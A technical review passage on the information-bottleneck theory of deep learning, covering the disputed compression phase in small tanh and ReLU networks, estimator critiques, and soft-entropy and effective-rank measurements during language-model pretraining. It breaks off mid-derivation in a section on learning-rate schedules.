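*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported the experiment that started the dispute. The inputs were strings of 12 binary values representing 12 points on a sphere, and the network had to sort the 4,096 possible strings into two classes. Rotating the sphere did not change the label probabilities, so the strings fell into 64 groups with the same label probabilities within each group. A layer could therefore reduce the input from 12 bits to at most 6 without losing information about the label.

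The network was tiny, with layers that narrowed from 12 units to 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Each hidden unit applied the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 such networks with different starting weights and training samples. They used no explicit regularization and trained with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples.

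To estimate the information in a layer, they divided the range of each unit's output into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each unit fell into for every input. The input fully determines this pattern of bins, so the conditional entropy $H(T \mid X)$ is zero and

$$I(X;T) = H(T) - H(T \mid X) = H(T).$$

The estimate is therefore the entropy of the bin patterns, which is 12 bits if all 4,096 inputs produce different patterns and 1 bit if the inputs are split evenly between two patterns.

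The layers followed similar paths in all 50 networks. Over the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers quickly gained information about the label. They then slowly lost information about the input for the rest of a run of about 10,000 epochs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby call the first period the fitting phase and the second the compression phase. The layers closest to the output compressed first and fastest.

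They also compared the size of the average gradient with how much the gradient varied between batches. Early in training the average was much larger than the variation, so successive updates pushed the weights in a consistent direction. Around epoch 350 the variation became larger, and the updates looked like random noise with a very small average. The paths in the information plane changed direction at about the same time.

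Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that the noise causes the compression. On their account, once the training error is small, the noisy updates make the weights move randomly among the settings that keep it small. This produces the most random distribution of weights that the error allows. They argue that this also maximizes $H(X \mid T)$, the uncertainty about the input that remains given the layer's activations. Since $I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T)$ and $H(X)$ is fixed, the layer's information about the input must then fall.

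They believed that compression is largely why deep networks do not overfit, and that extra layers help mainly by speeding up compression. A network with one hidden layer had still not captured the label well after 10,000 epochs, while one with six hidden layers had captured all the relevant information at its output within 400.

Their own results complicate the first conclusion, because even in the original experiment compression could remove information the network needed as well as information it didn't. Information about the label mostly kept rising during the compression phase when they trained on 85% of the patterns, but it fell substantially when they trained on 5%. They attribute this overfitting largely to compression.

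### Thirty bins and one tanh unit

The estimates come from binned activations, but the network passes the exact activations to the next layer, and these usually identify the input completely. In *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) explain that if the input varies continuously, a tanh network's true $I(X;T)$ is infinite for almost every choice of weights. If the input is one of $n$ equally likely examples, $I(X;T)$ is $\log_2 n$ in every layer and at every epoch, which is 12 bits for 4,096 patterns. The result also covers several other activation functions, but it does not fully cover the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and can therefore discard information. For transformers, the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues leads to much the same conclusion.

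The binned estimate changes during training because the activations move between bins. A single tanh unit shows this effect. Let its input $x$ be uniform between −1 and 1 and its output be $h = \tanh(wx)$, where $w$ is a weight that grows during training. The table gives the entropy for two sets of 30 bins. The first divides the output $h$ into equal intervals from −1 to 1, as in the 2017 experiment. The second divides $wx$, the value before tanh is applied, into equal intervals from −50 to 50.

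| Weight $w$ | Output bins in use | Entropy with equal bins for $h$ | Entropy with equal bins for $wx$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1.9 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 1 | 24 | 4.5 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 50 | 30 | 1.3 bits | 4.9 bits |

At a weight of 0.1, all outputs lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and occupy four bins. At a weight of 1, they spread over 24 bins. At a weight of 50, every bin contains some outputs, but about 97% of them are in the two outermost bins because tanh is nearly flat for large inputs. The estimate in the third column therefore rises and then falls, which looks like a fitting phase followed by compression, but the estimate with the other bins never falls.

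The unit loses no information in any of these cases. Tanh is strictly increasing, so in exact arithmetic $x = \operatorname{arctanh}(h)/w$ recovers the input from the output at every weight. On a real computer, rounding can lose some information. In common 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 9, so at a weight of 50 all values of $x$ above about 0.18 give the same output. But this loss is much smaller than the one estimated with 30 bins.

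In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) analysed a unit of this kind with normally distributed inputs and found the same rise and fall. They then applied both kinds of binning to the full network from 2017. The layers compressed when the bins were evenly spaced over the output, but most did not when the bins were evenly spaced over the input to the tanh function. When the bins were as fine as the computer's precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits, and only the smallest layers near the output compressed, close to the end of training.

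Adding noise to the activations before the measurement also makes $I(X;T)$ finite, but the result depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose one linear network multiplies its input by 1 and then by 1, and another multiplies by 10 and then by 0.1. Both compute the same function, so they generalize identically. If the input and the added noise both follow a normal distribution with variance 1, $I(X;T)$ after the first multiplication is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+w^2)$, where $w$ is the first multiplier. That is 0.5 bits for the first network and 3.3 bits for the second.

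### The case against a general compression phase

Saxe and colleagues tested each of the main claims from 2017 separately. They first replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, and estimated information by dividing the range of activations seen in training into 100 equal bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Two other estimation methods showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU, as did a larger network trained on handwritten digits. A function that levels off at both ends more gently than tanh produced only modest compression, and a smoothed version of ReLU produced none.

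These results fit the one-unit example. A tanh network that starts with small weights must enlarge them to compute most useful functions, and this pushes its units towards the flat parts of the curve. A ReLU unit is flat on only one side, so half of the inputs may give zero, but the others spread over more bins as the weight grows.

To test the role of noise, they trained the same networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each update from all the training examples and so adds no noise. The tanh networks still compressed and the ReLU networks still did not. The change from consistent to noisy gradients also occurred in networks that never compressed, so it cannot be what causes compression.

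The theoretical argument also has a gap. Random wandering describes how the weights would vary from one training run to another, while $I(X;T)$ measures how well the activations distinguish inputs within a single trained network. Saxe and colleagues point out that weights drawn from the most random distribution across runs need not produce a layer that is least informative about its inputs.

"On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning" tests the link between compression and generalization in linear networks, where both the test error and the information (with noise added for the measurement) can be calculated exactly. One linear network generalized well and another overfitted badly, but neither compressed. A tanh network trained on 30% of the original patterns compressed and still overfitted. Together with the original tanh network, which compressed and generalized, these examples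 cover all four combinations. They rule out a simple causal link, though a weaker statistical one could still exist.

Compression would have had little benefit in the linear networks, because every input mattered about equally to the output. Saxe and colleagues therefore built a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. The hidden layer's total information about the input rose throughout training, as did its information about the relevant inputs. Its information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was still learning the relevant ones.

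Of the four experiments, this last one gives the result closest to a probe curve that rises and falls. It is consistent with the theory's claim that training can remove irrelevant information, but the removal happened without a separate phase and was not visible in the total information. The result comes from a simple linear network and depends on assumed noise that the network did not contain.

### The reply from Tishby's side

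The two groups first argued in public while Saxe and colleagues' paper was under review. *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) describes the exchange. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They wrote that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that went through both phases. Saxe and colleagues replied with further experiments using two other estimators, and again found no compression in ReLU networks. Noshad and colleagues later applied a new estimator to the ReLU example and found both phases.

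The example shows that a ReLU network can appear to compress, so an activation function doesn't need two flat ends for this to happen. A single network that doesn't compress is still enough to refute the claim that compression is general. The example also has no bearing on the full-batch experiments, where tanh networks compressed without any noise in their updates.

Neither side changed its position much. In tutorial slides from September 2018, Tishby (2018) still attributed compression to the random dynamics of training. Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Tishby, again described a fast fitting phase and a slow compression phase, and said stochastic gradient descent caused both. The thesis also includes a study by Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi of infinitely wide networks, for which many of the quantities can be calculated directly.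 According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi did not observe a compression phase in that study.

Of the 21 empirical studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list, largely from a review by Geiger, six found compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results. The mixed group includes studies by Gabrié and colleagues and by Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell. The latter adapted the bins to the activations instead of fixing them in advance. Adaptive bins are less likely to be badly matched to a network, but this method still measures a binned copy that the network does not use.

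### Compression as clustering

One way to give $I(X;T)$ a meaningful value is to put the noise into the network itself. In 2019, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues added a small random number to the output of every unit, both during training and afterwards. The next layer then receives the noisy values, so inputs with very similar activations become hard to distinguish. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report that these networks performed about as well as ordinary ones and learned closely related representations when the noise was small.

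With noise in the network, the tanh classifier from 2017 still went through a long compression phase. Plots of one hidden layer showed that the information fell because activations for inputs with the same label gathered into tighter clusters, until the noise hid the differences within each cluster.

Ordinary networks form similar clusters, and the binned estimate detects them. If 4,096 inputs are spread evenly over 1,024 patterns of bins, the estimate is 10 bits. If each of the two classes later gathers into its own pattern, the estimate falls to 1 bit. The true information is 12 bits in both cases if no two inputs have exactly the same activations.

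On this reading, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured a real change in their networks' geometry but mislabeled it as compression, since the information in the strict sense did not change. Clustering can still affect a probe because, like neural collapse, it shrinks the differences within a class.

The clustering account does not support the claim about generalization. Goldfeld and colleagues built networks that generalized better when training prevented tight clusters from forming. The amount of data their method needs for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer, so their measurements come from fairly small networks.

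### Exact values in quantized networks

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the estimation error in a different way by training quantized networks, which round each activation to one of a limited number of values (256 with 8-bit rounding). Because the network computes with these rounded values, the entropy of a layer's activation patterns exactly equals the layer's mutual information with the inputs in the dataset.

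They first repeated the binned measurements on ordinary networks and found that the number of bins could change the results. With 30 bins, the estimates for the ReLU network violated the data-processing inequality, since a later layer appeared to contain more information about the label than an earlier one.

They then trained 50 quantized networks of each type on the task from 2017, using 8-bit rounding. They also trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits, with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units.

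| Network | Hidden layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh, 2017 task | Compression only in the last hidden layer | Compression |
| ReLU, 2017 task | No compression phase | Compression |
| ReLU, handwritten digits | Small compression phases | Compression |

The output layer compressed in all these experiments, as expected for a layer that only has to encode the class. In the tanh network, the earlier hidden layers stayed close to the maximum and changed very little. The original plots suggested a much stronger effect, with several layers moving far to the left. The results also support Saxe and colleagues on ReLU for the original task, but the digit network shows that ReLU layers can compress when they are narrow enough.

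The narrow digit network's accuracy peaked at around 90%, while wider networks exceeded 95%. In the wider networks, nearly every layer kept the maximum mutual information with the input throughout training, even with 8-bit rounding, because a layer with many units can give each image its own pattern. Rounding to 4 bits in the 2017 task lost more information and made the plots resemble the binned ones, but the networks also fitted the data less well. Binning may therefore hide distinctions that an ordinary network needs.

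Quantization settles what the mutual information is in these particular networks, but the result may not hold for other networks. Whether a compression phase occurs depends on the architecture, and Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not resolve the dispute over it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) try to rescue the theory by replacing the quantity on the horizontal axis with one based on synergy, the information that several inputs provide together but not separately. For example, if a label indicates whether two coin flips differ, neither flip alone reveals anything about the label, but the two together determine it.

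Westphal and colleagues compared the two versions on networks with five activation functions. They found compression only for tanh with the original version, but for all five with the new one. They also report consistent dynamics in an image classifier and in BERT during fine-tuning. But the new quantity is not $I(X;T)$, so a fall in it cannot confirm the original claim. They also still estimate it with bins, because slower methods would be impractical at every training step. Their results may describe a regular pattern in learning without showing that layers discard information about their input.

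*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* by Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) reports the largest experiment with well-defined values. They trained 375 networks on four datasets: the task from 2017, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Each unit in the measured layers outputs only 0 or 1, so a layer with $d$ units has at most $2^d$ patterns and can contain at most $d$ bits of information about the input.

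Estimating the mutual information between the input and a layer requires enough examples. If the layer has far more possible patterns than the dataset has inputs, almost every input gets its own pattern, and the estimate stays near the logarithm of the number of inputs whatever the true value is. Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that the roughly 800 test patterns from the 2017 task are enough for a layer of about seven units, and that 10,000 test images are enough for about ten. They restrict their analysis to layers within these limits, but several earlier studies used wider ones.

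They measured compression as the share of a layer's highest value that it had lost by the end of training:

$$\varrho = \frac{I_{\max} - \bar{I}_{50}}{I_{\max}},$$

where $I_{\max}$ is the highest estimate at any epoch and $\bar{I}_{50}$ is the average over the last 50 of 3,000 epochs. This number can never be negative, and random fluctuation alone would make it slightly positive. But a large majority of the experiments reached at least 25%, which is too much to dismiss as fluctuation. Stronger weight decay tended to increase it, most clearly for the 2017 task and CIFAR-10.

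In one network trained on handwritten digits, a layer ended with only slightly more than $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information, apparently because it had collapsed to about ten patterns, one for each digit. If so, the layer had erased the differences between images of the same digit, as in complete neural collapse. Such clear cases are rare in ordinary networks with continuous activations.

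In all the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plot in detail, information about the input was highest at the first epoch and then fell, without the initial rise that the theory predicts. They suggest that random weights produce varied patterns of zeros and ones in a binary network, whereas small starting weights in an ordinary network leave most activations in a few bins. The early rise in the 2017 plots may therefore have the same cause as the rise in the one-unit example.

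In a network trained on CIFAR-10, compression came early, and information about the label began to increase substantially only as compression ended. This reverses the order of the two phases in the theory. Compression also had no consistent relationship with accuracy on new data. It depended on the task, the architecture and the amount of regularization.

### What the theory can explain about probes

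The 2017 observation holds up better than its interpretation. Small tanh networks do form tighter clusters as they train, and networks with coarse or noisy activations can actually lose information about their inputs. But compression is not a general second phase of training, since many networks never show it and others go through it early. The full-batch experiments show that it does not require noise in gradient descent. The claim that compression explains good generalization has the least support. Some networks compress without generalizing well, others generalize well without compressing, and the 375 binary networks showed no consistent link.

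Even if a compression phase is real, we could infer little from it about how any one probe performs, because $I(X;T)$ measures all the information the layer contains about the input. Suppose the input consists of three independent coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a linear probe has to decode $a$. In the table, $a \oplus b$ is 1 if the first two flips differ and 0 if they match.

| What the layer contains | $I(X;T)$ | Best accuracy of a linear probe for $a$ |
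|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 3 bits | 100% |
| $a$ | 1 bit | 100% |
| $a \oplus b$, $b$, $c$ | 3 bits | 75% |
| $b$, $c$ | 2 bits | 50% |

If training moves the layer from the first row to the second, the layer loses two bits but the probe stays as accurate as before. If training moves it from the first row to the third, the probe gets worse but no information is lost, because $a \oplus b$ and $b$ together determine $a$. The layer has re-encoded $a$, and a nonlinear probe could still decode it perfectly. From the second row to the fourth, the total information rises while the property disappears completely.

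If a layer's information about the input falls below the number of bits needed to specify a property, no probe can decode that property perfectly. For a property with two equally common values, that threshold is 1 bit. The layers of a language model contain far more than that, so a decline in probe accuracy needs an explanation specific to the property. *Learning is Forgetting* applies the theory to language models with a different estimate, but that estimate is also a total for the layer, and a probing study requires the usable information about the property itself.

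## Compression measured during language-model pretraining

Two studies extend earlier work on compression in small classifiers to language models with billions of parameters. *Learning is Forgetting*, by Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, estimates how much a model's representations reveal about the text before and after each token. Li and colleagues measure how many directions the representations spread over. Both studies report that representations expand and then compress during pretraining. Their results differ on whether some models reach the compression stage, and neither study measures the total information in a layer.

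### Soft entropy

Binning every unit's output, as in the small-network experiments, would take too much memory in a large language model. Conklin and colleagues instead use a less memory-intensive estimator called soft entropy, which Conklin (2025) introduced in the thesis *Information Structure in Mappings*.

The method first scales each representation $z$ to length 1, so that only its direction matters. It then draws $m = 100$ random reference directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$ and calculates the cosine similarity between $z$ and each of them. A softmax turns these similarities into shares that add up to 1:

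$$q_i(z) = \frac{\exp(\cos(z, w_i)/\varepsilon)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z, w_j)/\varepsilon)}.$$

Reference directions closer to $z$ get larger shares, and the temperature $\varepsilon$ controls how much larger. At a very low temperature, the closest reference direction gets almost the whole share, much as in ordinary binning.

Averaging the shares over all the tokens in a sample gives a single distribution for the layer. Its entropy, $H(Z)$, is high if the vectors point in many directions and low if they crowd together. Conklin and colleagues divide it by its maximum, $\log m$, and average over layers. To connect the representations with the input $X$, they repeat the calculation using only the vectors that belong to a particular token $x$, which gives $H(Z \mid x)$. The estimate is then

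$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - \sum_x P(x)\, H(Z \mid x).$$

The label $x$ can also be a sequence of two, three or four tokens ending at the current position. Longer sequences are too rare to give usable estimates. For the output $Y$, the method uses the same number of tokens after the current position. Later positions draw on the current vector during training, so their prediction errors also shape that vector.

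A two-dimensional example shows how the estimate behaves. Suppose a text consists of equal numbers of "cat" and "dog", and every "cat" has one vector and every "dog" another. The true mutual information is then 1 bit. Suppose also that the four reference directions are east, north, west and south, and that "cat" points east and "dog" points somewhat north of east.

| Angle between "cat" and "dog" | Temperature | Estimated information | Linear probe accuracy |
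|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.1 | 1.00 bits | 100% |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0.47 bits | 100% |
| 30° | 0.1 | 0.01 bits | 100% |
| 30° | 0.5 | 0.05 bits | 100% |

The estimate falls almost to zero when the two vectors move closer together, even though a linear probe can still separate them perfectly. If the vectors also varied at random, moving them closer could reduce the probe's accuracy too, but not necessarily by a similar amount.

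### Expansion and compression in OLMo-2

Conklin and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, using 10,000 samples of web text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the estimated information about the output first rose. As the model's loss began to level off, its information about the current token fell while its information about the next token stayed roughly constant. The information-bottleneck theory predicts this order. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar course.

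The 1-billion-parameter model expanded in the same way but then oscillated and moved slowly away from the theoretical optimum. SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, also did not approach it. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity.

The Pythia models complicate this explanation. The 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, since Pythia trained on about 7.5% as many tokens as OLMo-2. They suggest that the smaller model had little enough data to be able to compress it, while the larger model had not trained for long enough. This is plausible, but the explanation allows either small or large models to compress first, so testing it requires an experiment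 that varies size and data separately.

The results also depart from the theory with longer contexts. When Conklin and colleagues used sequences of three or four tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model's information about the output fell along with its information about the input. They suggest that this happens because the text before and after a position comes from the same distribution, so a model can hardly compress one without the other. The formula allows a simpler explanation, because both estimates start from the same $H(Z)$ and can fall when the vectors crowd together, whatever those vectors represent.

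### The bound and the benchmarks

To measure how efficiently a model compresses, Conklin and colleagues divide its information about the output by its information about the input:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{I(Y;Z)}{I(X;Z)}.$$

If a model computes its representation from $X$ alone, the representation cannot contain more information about $Y$ than about $X$, so this ratio cannot exceed 1. Conklin and colleagues treat a ratio of 1 as the information-bottleneck bound. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, because the true bound can require a representation to contain more information about $X$ than about $Y$, and then even the best possible model would have a ratio below 1. They could calculate the bound numerically only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens.

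The limit of 1 also depends on $X$ including everything the model used. If $X$ is only the current token, the representation can contain information from earlier tokens about the next one, and the inequality may not hold.

Rare sequences can also distort the ratio. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurs only once, each label selects a single vector, whether the label describes the text before or after the position. The two conditional entropies are then averages over the same vectors, so the ratio is exactly 1 even for an untrained model. This effect could explain some of the apparent gain in optimality with longer contexts. Conklin and colleagues consider their four-token estimates noisy and rely mainly on shorter sequences.

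They also compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and average performance. The first three rows use single tokens as labels.

| Measure | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the output | 0.08 |
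| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Information about which answers people prefer | 0.76 |

Better models thus tended to have less information about the current token for the same amount of information about the next one. But optimality was almost uncorrelated (0.07) with scores on the instruction-following benchmark. Models from the same family share much of their design and training data, so the 47 models amount to fewer than 47 independent observations. The strongest correlation, in the last row, is hard to interpret because the preferred answers in the dataset were often also more correct.

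### What soft entropy leaves out

Soft entropy ignores the length of a vector. Conklin and colleagues cite evidence that length mostly encodes how frequent a token is, so a probe could detect frequency information that soft entropy misses. The method also reduces each vector to 100 similarities. Vectors in the 32-billion-parameter model have 5,120 components, so large changes in the remaining dimensions may have little effect on the estimate.

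With 100 reference directions, the estimate for a layer cannot exceed $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits, while identifying one of 1,000 equally common tokens takes about 10 bits. Across the finished models, the highest estimate for the current token was 0.15 of the maximum, or about 1 bit. Conklin and colleagues keep the text sample constant so that they can compare models and checkpoints, and they do not claim to measure the true entropy of a model's representations.

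The temperature needs adjusting to the number of dimensions $d$, because the typical cosine similarity between random directions is $1/\sqrt{d}$. The adjustment is approximately

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d \ln m}}.$$

Dividing the typical similarity by this temperature gives $\sqrt{2 \ln 100} \approx 3.0$ at any dimension. This keeps the softmax about equally sharp in small and large models, but it doesn't make any one temperature correct.

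Within these limits, the main pattern is fairly robust. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it persisted when Conklin and colleagues halved the number of reference directions or used two other text datasets. In the thesis, soft entropy also came close to the known entropy of normally distributed data, with errors between those of binning and clustering. But those tests used at most 256 dimensions, and a model's representations are unlikely to be normally distributed.

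### Effective rank and eigenvalue decay

Li and colleagues measure only the representations, not their relation to the text. They run 15,000 web texts through a model and take the last token's representation at the last layer as one vector per text. They then find the perpendicular directions along which these vectors vary and the variance $\lambda_i$ along each. They calculate the effective rank with the same formula as in the research on patch features, but from these variances instead of singular values, so the effective ranks are not comparable between the two. A second measure describes how quickly the variances fall from the largest to the smallest. If $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, a larger $\alpha$ means that the first few directions account for more of the variance. With four directions, the effective rank is 4 for $\alpha = 0$, about 3.5 for $\alpha = 1$ and about 2.4 for $\alpha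 = 2$.

Both measures changed in three phases in OLMo-2 models and in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In the first phase, while the learning rate was still rising, the representations collapsed onto a few directions. After 1,000 steps, OLMo-2 7B continued almost any prompt by repeating a word or phrase. In the second phase, the effective rank grew two- to threefold, and the models' agreement with n-gram statistics peaked. In the third, variance concentrated in the leading directions and the effective rank fell. OLMo-2 7B may have gone through another expansion and contraction later. The phases also appeared in intermediate layers.

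In the Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters, the correlation between effective rank and accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, was between −0.64 and −0.89. This is weak evidence that concentration improves a model. SciQ accuracy also rose during the expansion, and two quantities that both change steadily over training will correlate even if they are unrelated. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

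### A toy model of the three phases

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a linear network that converts each input into a few features and uses these to score several classes. The classes stand in for tokens. Training minimizes the same loss as in a language model. Under some simplifying assumptions, the size $s_i$ of the features along direction $i$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \eta\, g_i\, s_i,$$

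where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ measures how strongly the remaining errors push the features in that direction.

The network first separates the most common classes, because they contribute most to the gradient. Its predictions for those classes then become more confident, and the features expand in both dimensions. The rare classes separate last, when no unused dimensions remain, so the network encodes them along directions it already uses. The features grow fastest along the leading direction, and the effective rank falls.

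Growth in proportion to size cannot by itself cause the final fall in effective rank. If $g_i$ were equal for two directions, both would grow by the same factor and the effective rank would stay constant. For the rank to fall, the leading direction must also have a larger $g_i$. The table shows both cases for directions with starting sizes of 2 and 1, where the variances are the squares of the sizes.

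| Sizes | Variances | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 1.65 |
| 4 and 2 (both double) | 16 and 4 | 1.65 |
| 6 and 2 (the first triples, the second doubles) | 36 and 4 | 1.38 |

In the last row, the effective rank has fallen, but the variance along the second direction has quadrupled. If the noise stayed constant, a property encoded in that direction would have become easier to decode.

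The third phase disappeared when Li and colleagues made all classes equally common, or when they gave the network three dimensions for four classes. Three dimensions are still fewer than the number of classes, but they are enough to place four classes at equal distances from one another, so the third phase seems to require too few dimensions to do that. With a squared-error loss, the effective rank rose and then leveled off. Language models meet all three conditions, since a few tokens are very common, the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions, and the loss is cross-entropy. The toy model shows that these conditions can produce the phases, but not that they cause them in a transformer, which is nonlinear and in which learning one example also affects the others.

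### Leading directions and useful information

Li and colleagues also tested whether the directions with the most variance contain most of what a model uses. They measured SciQ accuracy after either removing the top ten directions or keeping only those ten. Guessing among the four answers gives an accuracy of 0.25.

| Model | All directions | Without the top 10 | Only the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
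| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 |

Even with the top 50 directions, accuracy was only slightly above 0.30 in these models. The high-variance directions were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for answering the questions. A model can concentrate its variance without losing the information needed to answer, because most of that information lies in low-variance directions. The small multi-output network that Lampinen and colleagues studied had the same property.

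Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, replicated the expansion and contraction in a 254-million-parameter model trained on about 100 billion tokens, though the timing and size of the changes differed between layers. They also trained a version that first learned formal logic. It scored higher than the ordinary model on 17 language tasks, averaging 87.4% against 77.3%, but ended with a lower effective rank, so a lower effective rank does not necessarily mean a less capable model.

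Other measures of dimension follow similar curves. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) reports that intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a representation's position locally, rises sharply and then declines during training. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) finds that intrinsic dimension is well below effective rank in trained models. The two can differ because one coordinate is enough to locate a point on a curve that winds through ten dimensions, even though the curve's points can vary along all ten. A linear probe can use all ten directions, so a low intrinsic dimension does not imply that the probe will do badly.

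In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many directions the tokens of a single document vary along. In Pythia-1.4B, this number dropped sharply, recovered, and then fell again late in training.

### Whether the turning points coincide

Soft entropy and effective rank agree on some models and disagree on others.

| Model | Effective rank after the initial collapse | Soft-entropy estimates |
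|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Rises, then falls | Expansion, then compression |
| Pythia-6.9B | Rises, then falls | Still expanding late in training |
| OLMo-2 1B | Rises, then falls | Expansion, then oscillation away from the bound |
| OLMo-2 7B | Rises, then falls, possibly twice | Expansion, then compression |

Conklin's thesis adds five runs of Pythia-410M, in which soft entropy fell early in training, rose and then fell again, much like the effective rank in Li and colleagues' three phases. For Pythia-6.9B, however, the soft-entropy estimates had not turned, so they have no turning point that could coincide with the one in effective rank.

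The methods differ in ways that could explain this. Li and colleagues use one vector per text from the last layer, while Conklin and colleagues use every token and average over layers. The effective rank also ignores the average of the vectors, which affects soft entropy. If training adds the same large vector to every representation, the variances and the effective rank stay the same, but soft entropy falls because all the representations now point in nearly the same direction. No information is lost in this case either, since subtracting the added vector would restore the original representations.

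### What either measure predicts for a probe

The estimated information about the current token can fall for two reasons. The vectors of all tokens may move closer together, which lowers $H(Z)$, or the vectors of the same token may spread apart as they encode more context, which raises $H(Z \mid X)$. In five BERT models that Conklin examined, vectors of the same token spread apart without any general compression. For roughly the first 100,000 steps, different tokens came to occupy separate regions. After that, the tokens' regions overlapped more, while the regions of two- and three-token sequences became more distinct. A probe for token identity might therefore get worse while a probe for something that depends on context gets better.

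Probe results from the same model families also suggest that overall compression is a poor guide to whether a property becomes harder to decode. In OLMo-2 7B, which compressed by both soft entropy and effective rank, lexemes became harder to decode but inflection became slightly easier. In Pythia-6.9B, lexeme accuracy tended to decline even though the model was still expanding as measured by soft entropy. Its effective rank was falling, which is compatible with the decline in lexeme accuracy but also with the slight improvement in inflection.

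Song and colleagues come closest to linking geometry with decoding. They derive a quantity from the geometry and compare it with probe accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, this quantity rose early, fell back slightly and then leveled off. Soft entropy could provide a more specific test because the labels need not be tokens, and Conklin suggests using parts of speech. Calculating both the soft entropy estimate for a probed property and the probe's accuracy at each checkpoint would show whether the two decline together. An estimate for the whole layer cannot show this. For autoregressive transformers, the injectivity theorem already implies that a falling estimate reflects a change in geometry and not a loss of information about the prompt.

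## Learning-rate schedules as a source of apparent rises and falls

Researchers usually plot probe accuracy, effective rank and similar measures against the training step. The learning rate, which scales each weight update, usually changes between checkpoints too. If decodability depends on the learning rate, a probe curve can rise or fall because the learning rate changed rather than because the network gained or lost anything.

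### The common schedules

Most schedules begin with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from near zero to its peak over a small part of training. A constant schedule then stays at the peak, and a linear schedule falls in a straight line. A cosine schedule falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

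where $t$ counts steps after the warmup and $T$ is their total number. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule keeps the rate at its peak for most of the run and then lowers it in a short final phase, the cooldown, which typically takes up the last 20% of training.

According to *ScheduleFree+* (2026), early large language models mostly used a cosine schedule ending at a tenth of the peak learning rate because influential DeepMind papers had used one. The paper says linear decay works as well or better. The table gives the learning rate as a percentage of its peak, ignoring warmup.

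| Training completed | Constant | Linear to zero | Cosine to 10% | WSD with linear cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 75% | 87% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 55% | 100% |
| 75% | 100% | 25% | 23% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 12% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

With a linear or cosine schedule, each checkpoint after warmup has a lower learning rate than the one before. Comparing checkpoints from a single run therefore cannot separate the effect of more training from the effect of a lower learning rate, however many checkpoints are compared.

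*ZEMA* (2026) compares two optimizers in runs that follow a cosine schedule over 3.2 billion tokens. A checkpoint at 0.4 billion tokens is therefore probably worse than the final result of a run planned to end there. The two optimizers can still be compared at each checkpoint because they share the schedule, and so can two properties probed at the same checkpoint.

### Why a high rate leaves the weights noisy

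Because training estimates gradients from small batches, every update includes some random error. The simplest case is a single weight $w$ with the loss $w^2/2$, which has its minimum at 0 and a curvature of 1. If the gradient error $\xi_t$ has a variance of 1, the update is

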